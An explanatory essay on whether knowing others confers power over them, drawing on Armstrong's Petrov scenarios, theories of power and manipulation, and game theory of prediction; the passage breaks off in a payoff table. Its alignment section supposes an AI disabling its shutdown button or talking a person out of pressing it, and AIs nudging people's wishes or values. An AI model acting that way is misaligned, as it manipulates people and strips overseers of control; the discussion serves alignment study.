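# Does Knowing More About Others Give an Agent Power Over Them?

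## The question and the terms it needs

An agent that knows what other people want and how they decide seems well placed to steer them. Salespeople, negotiators and parents use such knowledge, and so does software that chooses which video to show each viewer next. Philosophers, game theorists and economists have each asked, in their own terms, whether this knowledge alone gives its holder power over people. The question also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what the people they serve intend. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas asked a related theological question, whether people can choose freely if God already knows what they will choose.

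### Petrov's breakfast

Stuart Armstrong's *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* examines the question through six short scenarios. Armstrong, an alignment researcher, developed the idea with Rebecca Gorman and posted it on the forum LessWrong on 13 October 2020. The scenarios start from a real event. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air-defence officer, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when early-warning satellites indicated that five American missiles were in flight. Soviet strategy was to launch on warning. Petrov correctly took the alarm for a malfunction, partly because a real first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, and he did not report it as an attack.

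Three of the scenarios differ only in the date and in what we know. In one, the incident is over and everyone knows what Petrov decided. In another, it is over but the news has not reached us. In the last, the alarm is still sounding and Petrov has not yet decided. Armstrong thinks it would be odd if Petrov's freedom depended on which of these held. Petrov does not lose whatever freedom he had in the bunker when someone outside learns what he did, or when time passes.

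Now suppose we learn that Petrov ate porridge that morning, and that if he had eaten eggs he would have decided the other way. (The menu is invented. Armstrong admits in a footnote that he has no idea what Petrov ate.) This is more unsettling than knowing the outcome, because we now know a specific cause, and it has nothing to do with Petrov's own reasons. If asked why he stayed silent, he would talk about the number of missiles, not his breakfast.

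In the next version, someone deliberately gives Petrov the porridge to settle his decision, which Armstrong calls manipulation. In the last, a man with a gun takes Petrov hostage and forces him not to pass on the report, which Armstrong calls coercion.

Armstrong says of the deliberate porridge that "all we have done here is add knowledge", but the step also adds a cook, who has several things the onlooker lacked. The cook knew before breakfast what effect the porridge would have, while the onlooker may have learned it years later, when it was too late to use. The cook also controlled the menu, wanted a particular decision, and chose the food to bring it about.

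Armstrong also asks why the purpose should matter, given that somebody has to decide what Petrov eats. Even if Petrov chose for himself, he could only choose from what the kitchen had that morning. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) supplies an answer. Jones and a rival for the same job are in a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into one another. On the way to the interview, Jones deliberately bumps the rival out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse the bump Jones planned. Similarly, Petrov had to eat something, but it still matters whether someone picked the food to steer him.

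The gunman also needs to know less about Petrov than the cook does, who has to know a remarkable fact about how Petrov's mind works. The gunman has to know only that Petrov would rather not die, which is true of nearly everyone. So a person can have a great deal of power over another while knowing almost nothing particular about them. This leaves open whether someone who knows a great deal about another person thereby has power over them.

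### From knowing to acting

We can write *D(b)* for the decision Petrov reaches after breakfast *b*, which makes the gap between the onlooker and the cook easier to see. In the story, *D*(porridge) is silence and *D*(eggs) is a report to his superiors. Getting from knowing about Petrov to controlling him requires five links.

1. Knowing: the agent has some knowledge of Petrov's desires, his beliefs or his way of deciding.
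2. Predicting: the agent can turn this into a forecast of *D* that beats chance. For steering, the forecast has to cover more than one breakfast. Someone who knows only that Petrov will stay silent has no idea what would change his mind.
3. Having a lever: the agent controls *b*, or something else that Petrov's decision depends on.
4. Having an aim: the agent prefers one decision to the other.
5. Acting on it: the agent picks *b* because of what *D(b)* will be.

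The chain can break at any of these points. A biographer might know Petrov's character thoroughly and still guess wrong about that night. Even if his decision must have had causes, that doesn't make it predictable. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that even if earlier events fix every later one, perfect prediction does not follow in any world with laws of nature like ours. A flawless predictor of people therefore belongs only in philosophers' thought experiments. Real predictors do better than chance by some margin, and the size of that margin matters a lot.

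A foreign analyst who correctly forecasts Petrov's silence but cannot reach the bunker has no way to influence him. An ordinary army cook can influence him but aims only to get breakfast out. Another cook might know everything, badly want him to stay silent, and still serve whatever the weekly menu lists.

The later links can also be present without the earlier ones. A cook who believes a crank theory that eggs cause wars might serve porridge to save the world. This cook has an aim and acts on it, but if the theory is false, the porridge does nothing to prevent war. A reader who replied beneath Armstrong's post made a related point about the law: a person who pulls the trigger of an empty gun, believing it loaded, can be guilty of attempted murder. People can therefore be blamed for what they believe and intend even when their beliefs are false and give them no power over the outcome.

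The same reader raised a harder objection to Armstrong's claim that knowledge does not turn an innocent act into manipulation. Armstrong holds that if serving eggs was fine while the server was ignorant of the effect, it does not become manipulation when the server finds out. The reader's counterexample is an adult who hands a child what looks like a water pistol but fires a dangerous chemical. The better the adult could foresee what the child would do, the more the adult is to blame, even though the child freely pulls the trigger. As foresight improves, an act can move from negligence through manslaughter to murder.

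The objection is right about blame, because someone who knows what will happen and can act has to answer for the result, whether or not they aimed for it. But it does not show that foresight amounts to manipulation. A server who learns that eggs will start a war and serves them anyway, because Petrov likes eggs, has done something terrible without steering him.

Philosophers also disagree about how much of an aim manipulation requires. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a hypothetical Instagram algorithm that shows people right-wing propaganda videos, then shows them more as their visceral reactions keep them scrolling. The algorithm gives viewers new desires by bypassing their rational decision-making, but it is far from obvious that any part of it intends this. Relatively few philosophers have tried to define manipulation without intention, because such a definition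 risks including far too much. For software, the fourth link may be just the quantity the program maximizes, such as time on the site, without any intention to persuade.

### A doctor, a patient and five terms

The Petrov story is too strange to illustrate ordinary definitions. A plainer case is a doctor who wants a patient to take a medically necessary drug. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King used this case in a 1986 book on informed consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it.

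Influence is any effect of one agent's act on what another believes, wants or does. It need not be intended or even noticed. For example, a doctor influences a patient if she yawns while describing his illness and the yawn leads him to think the illness is trivial.

Power over someone is the ability to get what one wants from them, whether or not one uses that ability. If a patient would take a drug as soon as their doctor urged them to, the doctor has this power even on days when they don't discuss the drug. Philosophers have several competing theories of what such an ability consists in.

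Persuasion means influencing someone by giving them reasons and leaving the judgement to them. A doctor persuades a patient by explaining what a drug does and what is likely to happen without it, answering questions, and letting the patient decide.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement. In Faden, Beauchamp and King's version, the doctor makes it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient, intimidated and hoping for a better relationship with the doctor, agrees without being convinced that the drug is the best course. Other doctors might exaggerate the danger or choose their words for their effect. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. People disagree about whether such wording is manipulative, and about how to define manipulation.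 Cohen (2025) says in *An Elusive Concept* that there is still no broad philosophical theory of manipulation.

Coercion is influence that works by removing options or attaching threats to them. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, such as staff holding a patient down and injecting a drug, from coercion that works on the will, such as a doctor saying "take it or find another doctor". The doctor is making a threat, because the patient would be left worse off for refusing. If the doctor instead said "take it and I will waive my fee", that would be an offer, because the patient would be better off for agreeing. Many theorists hold that only threats coerce, though some think that an offer to a desperate enough person can too.

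The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which perverts the way the person reaches decisions. The gun narrows Petrov's options without changing how he thinks, while the porridge leaves him every option he had.

These terms overlap by design. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power alongside persuasion, coercion and physical force. On that view, all of them are ways of exercising an ability that someone can also have without using it. Having the ability and exercising it differ more than they seem to. Most theorists, Kiener reports, think that a threat coerces only if the victim complies because of it. The real Petrov stayed silent without a gunman present. If there had been one, and Petrov had stayed silent only because he disbelieved the satellites, then on this view the gunman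 would not have coerced him, though the gunman would still have had power over him.

None of these definitions should include wrongness. Another reader of Armstrong's post said that a well-behaved AI ought to serve the porridge, since doing so prevents a nuclear war. The reader added that people hire therapists, fitness instructors and teachers to manipulate them into becoming better. Armstrong agreed that saving the world was a clearly positive case, but still wanted to find out what people value when they ask not to be manipulated.

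The doctor's case also shows the difference between knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the person. What doctors know about drugs and diseases is knowledge of the subject. They may also know that this patient dreads hospitals, trusts anyone in a white coat and hates to disappoint people, which is knowledge of the person. The patient's blood pressure is a fact about the patient, but knowing it counts as knowledge of the subject because it doesn't show what the patient wants, believes or will decide.

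Persuasion relies mostly on knowledge of the subject and manipulation more on knowledge of the person, but either can draw on both. A doctor who wants to explain a drug well has to find out what the patient has misunderstood, and a doctor who wants to frighten the patient can do it with accurate statistics. So when a well-informed agent changes someone's mind, its success alone doesn't show which kind of knowledge it relied on.

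### Why alignment raised the question

People who build an AI system to serve someone's wishes cannot write all those wishes down in advance, so the system has to learn them, which is the first link of the chain. It also has to predict how people will react to its acts, or it will serve them badly. And a useful system always has some way to affect people. In Armstrong's example, an AI butler must either give Petrov some breakfast or let him go hungry, and it may know what follows from each. Armstrong concludes that we have to accept a system that often knows ahead of time what we will decide, knows how to change that decision, and cannot help affecting it.

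This is awkward because people's wishes can change. If designers reward a system for satisfying those wishes, it can do well by fulfilling them or by nudging people towards wishes that are easier to fulfil. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, gives a starker case in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Suppose a person wants to shut an AI down. The AI could disable the button, or it could talk the person out of wanting to press it. Engineers can check whether the button works, but it is much harder to say how that persuasion differs from good advice, because even a true fact can change what somebody wants.

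One question is whether knowledge about others gives an agent any power by itself, or only helps it direct whatever means it has of influencing them. If those means matter most, an AI that understands people deeply but can do little is less worrying than one that understands them poorly but controls their options.

A second issue, on which Armstrong and Byrnes disagree, is whether intelligent agents can avoid manipulating one another. For Armstrong, knowing more about a person changes nothing by itself, and an agent can know exactly how breakfast will affect Petrov without manipulating him. Byrnes thinks that the better an agent models someone, the less sense it makes to say that the agent is or is not manipulating them. If he is right, the problem arises well before anyone forms an aim. On his account, we feel manipulated when the causes of our action trace back to someone else's will instead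 of our own, and we treat our own will as if it had no cause. An agent that can see the causes of a person's will sees their deepest desires as one more effect of circumstances, many of which the agent controls.

The remaining question is whether to limit what an agent may know about people or only what it does with that knowledge. Armstrong calls limiting its knowledge foolish. He prefers a form of indifference, in which the system knows how its actions affect our decisions but gives that effect no weight when it chooses. Byrnes has considered making an AI bad at manipulation even if it wants to manipulate, like an excellent engineer who is socially clueless, but he doubts that a very capable system would stay that way. He also has doubts about indifference, because he does not think an AI can explain something new and difficult to a person without caring whether the person understands it.

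## Philosophical accounts of power and what knowledge adds to them

Philosophers and political scientists have given at least four influential accounts of power. Superior knowledge of other people adds more to an agent's power on some of these accounts than on others, but it is not quite enough on any of them.

### Power as a difference made

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposes that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but this doesn't show that he has power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who directs the traffic into a side street does have power over the drivers, because without him they would have gone straight on.

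He turned this into a number. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and *p*₂ the probability if A does not. The amount of A's power, for that act and that response, is

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

In one of Dahl's examples, a student has about a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 1%, so *M* is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him for not reading it, the chance rises to 99%, and *M* is 0.98.

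The formula does not refer to what A knows. Dahl separates the base of someone's power (here, the right to fail students) from the means of using it (the threat), and describes the base as inert until somebody exploits it. Knowing the student well would at best be part of the base.

Such knowledge can still matter a great deal, because it helps A choose what to do. Suppose a friend could say any of three things to a student who has a 10% chance of reading the book. One remark would raise the chance to 90%, and the other two would not change it. A friend who picks at random has an *M* of about 0.27 on average, while a friend who knows which remark will work has an *M* of 0.8. If none of the remarks would have any effect, even perfect knowledge of the student would not increase the friend's *M*.

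Dahl also described a case in which someone has perfect knowledge of others but no power over them. He and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on the Senate's votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no record of what senators did before each vote, so they took a senator's own vote as a sign of which side he had worked for. Suppose a senator never takes a position beforehand and always votes as he guesses the majority will. If he guesses perfectly, every bill he votes for passes and every bill he votes against fails, so he tops the ranking even though the Senate has power over him and he has none over it. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. *Power and luck* (2012) discusses Brian Barry's definition of power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one desires. The chameleon has no power by this definition either, because he changes no outcomes.

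Dahl's test is too strict in one respect. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) describes three assassins who push a car over a cliff with a victim in the trunk. Any two could have done it, so the victim would have died even if one had not taken part, yet each helped cause the death. Similarly, three friends might all press the student to read the book when any two would have been enough. No single friend was needed, but it would be odd to call them all powerless. Correcting the test for such cases counts more people as having power, but everyone it adds did something to bring the result about.

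### Power over what people want

The social theorist Steven Lukes thinks that approaches like Dahl's detect only the most visible kind of power, in which people openly disagree and one side wins. Other critics had already pointed out that people can exercise power by keeping an issue off the agenda, so that no vote takes place. Lukes added that the powerful may shape what others believe and want, so that no conflict arises. This kind of power is hard to study, because people who accept their rulers may do so because someone has misled them or because they approve.

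Lukes doesn't require someone with this kind of power to understand how people come to want things, though a person who did would seem ideally placed to exercise it. On his account, people can shape what others want without intending to, and without realising that they have any power. For example, a landowner whose tenants grew up thinking their place in life was natural may never have thought about it.

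Power of this kind can also produce knowledge. A father who has brought up his daughter to want the career he chose for her will be very good at predicting her choice. His power over her made her easy to predict, though an onlooker who saw only how accurate he was might conclude that his power came from his insight.

### Ability, resources and a passcode

The philosopher Peter Morriss also treats power as an ability that an agent can have without using it. He warned against confusing this ability with the resources behind it, a mistake he called the vehicle fallacy. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is not itself the power to make people drunk. Anyone who takes the saying "knowledge is power" literally makes this mistake.

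Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that there is no fallacy if we measure resources relative to what others have. How much power a sum of money gives depends on how much money everyone else has. Some knowledge works the same way. A tip about how a committee will vote is most useful to someone when nobody else has it.

Morriss also distinguished ability from "ableness". Roughly, ability is what people can do in suitable conditions, and ableness is what they can do in their actual conditions. A pianist on a desert island without a piano has the ability to play but not the ableness. Knowledge of people often gives only ability. For example, a skilled hostage negotiator with no phone line to the building cannot use that skill.

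Knowledge comes closest to being power when the agent already has the means to use it. In *Power* (Weatherson 2024), a character called Lupin knows that the passcode of a phone is 220348. He could have typed those digits without knowing they were the passcode, but knowing lets him unlock the phone deliberately instead of by a lucky guess. There are a million possible six-digit codes, so this is a large gain, but only if he can get hold of the phone.

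Abizadeh has a similar case involving two people, in the style of Roman comedy. A household god has arranged things so that whenever a master tries to treat his slave badly, he ends up treating her well, and vice versa. He affects her constantly but never gets what he wants. Once he works this out, he aims at the opposite of what he wants and gets his way every time. Only his knowledge has changed, so knowledge can be the one thing an agent is missing. But he already owned the slave, and he learned where his own acts would lead, not what she wanted.

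Dahl gives a milder example, in which a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the boy reliably goes swimming instead. Dahl calls this negative power. A father who noticed the pattern might try to get the lawn mowed by suggesting a swim.

### Power that nobody uses

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts from Roman slavery. A slave with an easygoing master might do as he liked all day, but only because the master allowed it. Pettit counts this as domination, which means that one agent can interfere in another's choices more or less at will, even if it never does. In his modern example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to at election time, so the worker can speak only with the employer's permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists disagree about whether domination consists in having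 such power or in exercising it, and Pettit holds that having it is enough.

Pettit defines interference to include removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and credibly threatening to do so. He also includes deceiving people about an option or manipulating how they see it. This brings superior knowledge closer to power than the other accounts do, because an agent who knew exactly what to say to make a listener misjudge their options would need little more than the ability to talk to them. On Pettit's account, that agent could dominate the listener without ever having lied to them.

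Even then, knowledge would not be sufficient, because the power also has to be unchecked. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Laws can ensure this, and sometimes social norms or the prospect of ostracism are enough.

Pettit also holds that people who dominate must know they have the means to interfere. Without that knowledge, they have the material resources but, strictly speaking, are unable to use them. Lukes, by contrast, allows for power that its holder knows nothing about. The knowledge Pettit requires, however, is about one's own position. A master must know that he can punish a slave, but he can know this while understanding almost nothing about what the slave thinks or wants.

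### Some people who know a lot

Abizadeh's example of a mafia godfather is a counterexample to the strong claim that to know someone's desires is to have power over them. The godfather's henchmen understand his aims so well that they carry out his wishes before he voices them, and they kill a police officer whose investigation he has not heard about. Although they know his desires, he is the one with power, even in a version where he is bedridden and could not punish them if they stopped. An underling who could change what the godfather wanted, and not just anticipate it, would be better placed, because, as Abizadeh points out, shaping the preferences of someone like the godfather is a good way of getting what one wants.

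An astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second but can't hurry or delay it, because he has no means of affecting it. The same prediction can, however, give someone power over people. In 1504 Christopher Columbus was stranded in Jamaica, where the islanders had stopped feeding his crew. He learned from an almanac that a lunar eclipse was coming and told them that his god would darken the moon in anger. After the eclipse, the islanders brought food again. Columbus gained power over them by using his knowledge of the moon to frighten them, and he needed to know very little about the islanders themselves.

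A prisoner may understand a guard's temper and habits far better than the guard understands his. He also has an aim, but he mostly lacks a lever, though less completely than the astronomer because he can talk to the guard. If he discovers that the guard is lonely or short of money, he may be able to get favours, and then he has some power in Dahl's sense. Otherwise his knowledge only helps him stay out of trouble by adapting to the guard.

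At the extreme, the prisoner might come to want only what the warden wants. IEET's *Freedom*, a post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies about Pettit's theory, treats it as absurd that he could make himself free in this way. He would not become powerful either, by Abizadeh's test, which is whether the outcome would change if the person's wishes changed. The adapted prisoner gets everything he wants, but he would still be locked in if he began to want to go home.

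A confidant who could ruin a friend by revealing a secret has both knowledge and a lever. If the confidant never would, the last two links are missing, the aim and the action. The accounts disagree about this case:

- Dahl's definition concerns what A *can* get B to do, but his measure compares B's responses with and without some act by A. A confidant who never uses the secret leaves no effect to measure.
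- Morriss's account implies that the power exists and goes unused.
- For Pettit, the question is what holds the confidant back. If it is only affection, the friend depends on the confidant's goodwill much as the worker depends on the employer's.

Niko Kolodny, whose rival theory Pettit discusses, is more concerned with subordination. On Pettit's reading, a stronger party can undo subordination by refusing to exercise or endorse their power. Some other theorists use "domination" only for power backed by a social structure, which would exclude most friends who know a person's secrets.

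The secret also differs from knowledge of the friend's desires, because its danger comes from what other people would do if they heard it. A blackmailer who had it would, like Petrov's gunman, need to know almost nothing else about the victim.

All the links may be present when a doctor persuades a patient. Suppose a doctor wants a patient to accept a vaccine, knows he is afraid of needles, and describes the vaccine in the way most likely to calm him. For Dahl, this is power if the patient would otherwise have refused. Lukes uses "power over" for effects that go against people's interests, so a doctor who does the patient good has a different, beneficent kind of power. For Pettit, it matters whether the patient can safely refuse or get a second opinion, and whether anyone can discipline a doctor who lies. The fifth link is missing if the doctor gives every patient the same facts in the same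 order, whatever the likely effect.

### Foreknowledge without interference

Aquinas's question about God's foreknowledge is much older than he was. Boethius, a Roman philosopher writing in prison in the 520s, argued that knowing what people will choose does not force them to choose it. If you see a man sitting, he must be sitting, but your seeing him does not keep him in the chair. Boethius separated two claims that are easy to confuse:

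- Necessarily, if God knows that the man will sit, then he will sit.
- If God knows that the man will sit, then he will necessarily sit.

If anybody knows that a man will do something, he will do it, because nobody can know something false. His freedom would be threatened if he had to do it, but that doesn't follow from somebody's knowing that he will. Boethius added that God sees all of time at once, as we see the present. Aquinas compared this to someone who sees a whole road from a height, while the travellers on it cannot see those coming behind them.

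The best objection doesn't rely on causes, and the philosopher Nelson Pike gave a well-known version of it in 1965. Suppose God believed long ago that a man would mow his lawn on Saturday. Nobody can now change what God believed, and God cannot be wrong, so the belief guarantees that the man will mow. It seems to follow that when Saturday comes he can do nothing else, even though the belief did not make him do it. Aquinas, who knew an argument of this kind, answered it by appealing to God's eternity. William of Ockham answered that a past belief about the future is not settled in the way that other past facts are.

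Philosophers still argue about these replies, but the objection does not apply to a predictor that can be wrong. If a neighbour or a computer predicted last week that the man would mow the lawn and he does not, the prediction was mistaken.

Boethius's argument covers only someone who foresees an action and merely watches it, because his observer had no part in getting the man to sit down. It does not cover an agent that acts on what it foresees, like the cook who picked Petrov's breakfast.

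Aquinas held that God's knowledge, together with God's will, causes things, much as a craftsman's knowledge causes what he makes. He therefore had to argue further that God can move people's wills without taking away their freedom. An online essay, *Agency engineering*, attributes to Aquinas the view that freedom survives mostly because God is not interested in interfering, which is hard to reconcile with his position. But the essay is right to warn that some of those who control AI systems for predicting behaviour will want to interfere.

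### Whether being predictable is a loss in itself

Some writers go further and suggest that predicting a person accurately diminishes them, whatever the predictor does with the prediction. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) propose a test of agency modelled on Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. An AI system would try to predict a person's choices from their past behaviour, bodily signals and perhaps brain recordings. Above a certain accuracy (they give 30% as an example), the system would "preempt" the person's agency. They cite brain-scanning experiments in which simple classifiers did better than chance at predicting people's choices several seconds ahead, such as which hand to press a button with or whether to add or subtract two numbers.

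The 30% threshold can't be right as it stands, because a coin toss predicts a choice between two buttons half the time without reducing anyone's agency. Even if the threshold allowed for chance, it would be unclear what the person had lost. A classifier that uses brain activity from just before a choice may be detecting an early stage of the person's own decision. Some people are easy to predict because of what they care about. Friends of a very honest woman can be almost certain that she will hand in a wallet she finds, and she is no less in control of herself than someone who might keep it.

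A reader who commented on *Agency engineering* argued that a perfect predictor is possible only in a deterministic universe, and that the determinism, rather than the prediction, threatens free will. If determinism does take away free will, people were unfree before anyone predicted them. This fits Armstrong's view that merely learning what Petrov did doesn't take away his freedom.

Mitelut and colleagues' own definition of agency also counts against the idea that prediction alone reduces it. Drawing partly on Pettit, they define agency by whether a person will have several valuable goals to choose from and the ability to achieve them. A predictor that doesn't share or act on its forecasts takes away neither. The losses of agency in their simulations come from systems that influence people. An AI that only makes truthful recommendations can still amplify chance biases in what simulated people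 choose. If it can also affect their values, it can change their goals drastically, even when its influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. The simulations are simple, so they show how such a loss could happen but not how likely it is among real people.

*Agency engineering* argues more broadly that people's intentions come largely from their culture, institutions and one another, so an AI that faithfully serves those intentions may also change them. For example, an AI asked to cure cancer might shift people's views about which treatments or experiments are acceptable. They might then approve of its solution only because it had changed their standards. This is a serious problem for judging an AI by whether people are happy with the results, but it too depends on the AI doing something, not just on what it knows.

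People may also change their behaviour because they believe someone can predict them. Michel Foucault made a similar point about surveillance, using Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates cannot tell whether anyone is watching and so behave as if someone always is. An employee who thinks company software can foresee resignations might stop looking at job advertisements. This loss comes from the employee's belief, so it would be just as great if the software didn't work.

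If the software does work, the forecast's effect on employees depends largely on what the employer can do with it. If the employer can do nothing, an employee who doesn't know about the forecast loses nothing. If the employer could quietly deny a promotion to anyone likely to leave, and nobody could stop it, on Pettit's account the employee already depends on the employer's goodwill, even if they get the promotion. In that case the employer's power comes from its control over promotions, and the forecast helps it decide whom to use that power against.

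## Game theory: when predicting another player helps and when it hurts

An employer with a forecast also controls promotions, so it is hard to tell how much of its power comes from the forecast. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can isolate the effect of prediction by fixing what each player can do and then letting one predict the other.

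### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin with heads or tails showing. P, the predictor, wins a dollar from Q if the coins match and pays her a dollar if they don't. Suppose P foresees Q's choice with probability *p* and copies it. His average gain per round is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

If he predicts correctly 60% of the time, he makes 20 cents a round on average, and if he is always right, he makes a dollar. The rules already give him a goal and a coin to play, so he lacked only a prediction of the other player's choice.

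In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the option to simulate the other player before choosing never makes the simulator worse off and never makes the simulated player better off. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proved this for games in which the simulator gives up some of its payoff to run the simulation. Such simulation might be possible if the other player is an AI system whose code is available.

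Q can defend herself simply by tossing her coin. P will then be right half the time however well he understands her, and his gain falls to zero. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, give the example of a robot that uses a random number generator to choose its moves in rock-paper-scissors. An opponent who knows the robot's whole strategy knows only that each move has a one-in-three chance, which doesn't help him win. An opponent who can also foresee the generator's output wins every time. So a player can know exactly how another decides and still be unable to make a useful forecast.

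Monkeys can learn this defence. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, monkeys played matching pennies against a computer. The simplest program chose at random. Better ones looked for patterns in the monkey's recent choices, and the best also used the monkey's past rewards. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) reanalysed the data and reports that the monkeys came closer to an even, unpredictable mix of the two choices as the program improved. The monkeys presumably didn't know what the program was doing, but they earned fewer rewards when they played predictably.

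Q loses nothing by tossing a coin only because heads and tails are equally good for her. A shopper who wants to hide which of two coats she prefers can also choose at random, but half the time she will go home with the one she likes less.

### The paradox of omniscience

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and we can treat these ranks as payoffs.

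| | P swerves | P goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Q swerves** | Q gets 3, P gets 3 | Q gets 2, P gets 4 |
| **Q goes straight** | Q gets 4, P gets 2 | Q gets 1, P gets 1 |

P does best by doing the opposite of what Q does. Suppose he predicts her choice with accuracy *p* and makes his best reply to the prediction. Q knows his accuracy and how he chooses his reply, but she doesn't know his prediction this time.

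If Q goes straight, P foresees it with probability *p* and swerves, which gives her 4. Otherwise he expects her to swerve and goes straight himself, and the crash gives her 1. On average she gets

4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

If Q swerves, P foresees it with probability *p* and goes straight, which gives her 2. Otherwise he swerves too, and she gets 3. On average she gets

2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*

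Going straight is better for Q if 1 + 3*p* > 3 − *p*, which holds when *p* is more than one half. At 90% accuracy, Q goes straight and gets 3.7, while P gets 1.9.

Suppose neither driver can predict the other. Chicken then has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) in which each goes straight half the time and gets 2.5 on average, more than the 2 P gets when he can predict. But Chicken has two other equilibria, in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves. Kovařík and colleagues point out that how much P loses by being able to predict depends on which equilibrium he would otherwise have been in. If he would always have swerved, he loses nothing, because he would have got 2 anyway.

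The political scientist Steven Brams named this the paradox of omniscience. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), he considers games between an ordinary player and a "superior being" who knows what that player will do. The paradox is fairly unusual, occurring in eight of the 78 essentially different games in which two players have two options each and strictly rank the four outcomes. In six of the eight, including Chicken, the superior being's omniscience gives the ordinary player their best outcome and the superior being a worse one. In the other two, the ordinary player still comes out ahead but gets only their second-best outcome.

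P does worse because Q knows he will give way when he predicts that she will go straight. Once she has decided to go straight, greater accuracy helps him by reducing crashes, and his average payoff is 1 + *p*. If she doesn't know he can predict her, and goes straight half the time, his average payoff is 2 + *p*. At 90% accuracy, P therefore gets 2.9 if his skill is secret and 1.9 if Q knows about it.

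P could also escape by committing himself. If he throws his steering wheel out of the window while Q watches, she has to swerve, and he gets 4 without predicting anything. A reader of an online post about a similar game observed that a rock on the accelerator would beat any intelligent opponent at Chicken. In economists' models of pricing and persuasion, the better-informed side often commits itself first, so its knowledge is less likely to backfire this way.

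### Can a rational player regret knowing something?

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a game that Soares and Fallenstein described in 2015. A human and an AI that can fully simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human knows almost nothing about how the AI works except that it is a very good predictor. She reasons that it will foresee whatever she writes and adjust, so she writes 9. The AI foresees this and writes 1.

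Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. A rational agent whose choice doesn't affect anyone else's should never regret knowing more, because it can always act as if it didn't know. A hiker with a weather forecast, for example, can ignore it and be no worse off than a hiker without one.

In a game, though, the other player's choice depends on what she expects. If the human has already written 9, an AI that ignores its forecast and writes 5 gets nothing instead of a dollar. To profit from ignoring the forecast, the AI would have had to convince her beforehand that it would do so. That requires a commitment she can see, in addition to setting the knowledge aside.

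Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which even free, optional simulation can hurt the player who has it. The simulator chooses up or down, and the other player chooses left or right. Without simulation, the other player does better by choosing left, whatever the simulator does. The simulator's best reply is down, so the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1. If the simulator can predict the other player's choice first, the other player can choose right instead. The simulator's best reply is then up, which gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2. Free simulation adds this second equilibrium. If someone paid the simulator even a small amount to simulate, only the equilibrium that is worse for the simulator would remain.

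The objection suggests that an agent could avoid this problem by following whatever policy it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, such as going straight at anyone who is counting on it to swerve. This works only if Q believes that P follows such a policy. She would then swerve, and his knowledge would no longer hurt him. But if both drivers follow such a policy, they may crash.

Brams tried to resolve the paradox by changing the rules. In his "theory of moves", players make initial choices and can then switch strategies in response to each other. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player makes a single choice without seeing the other's, and that other divine properties can also be liabilities in such games. They seem to disagree mostly about which rules apply. Governments in a crisis can often change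 course in response to each other, but two drivers about to collide may not have time.

### Games in which prediction helps both players

Brams later worked with the mathematician Marc Kilgour on cases in which a predictor does well even though the other player knows about the predictions. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, use Iran's nuclear programme as an example. Iran is Q and can develop nuclear weapons or not. Israel is P and can attack Iran's facilities or not. Their rankings are:

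| | Israel does not attack | Israel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Iran does not develop weapons** | Iran gets 3, Israel gets 4 | Iran gets 1, Israel gets 2 |
| **Iran develops weapons** | Iran gets 4, Israel gets 1 | Iran gets 2, Israel gets 3 |

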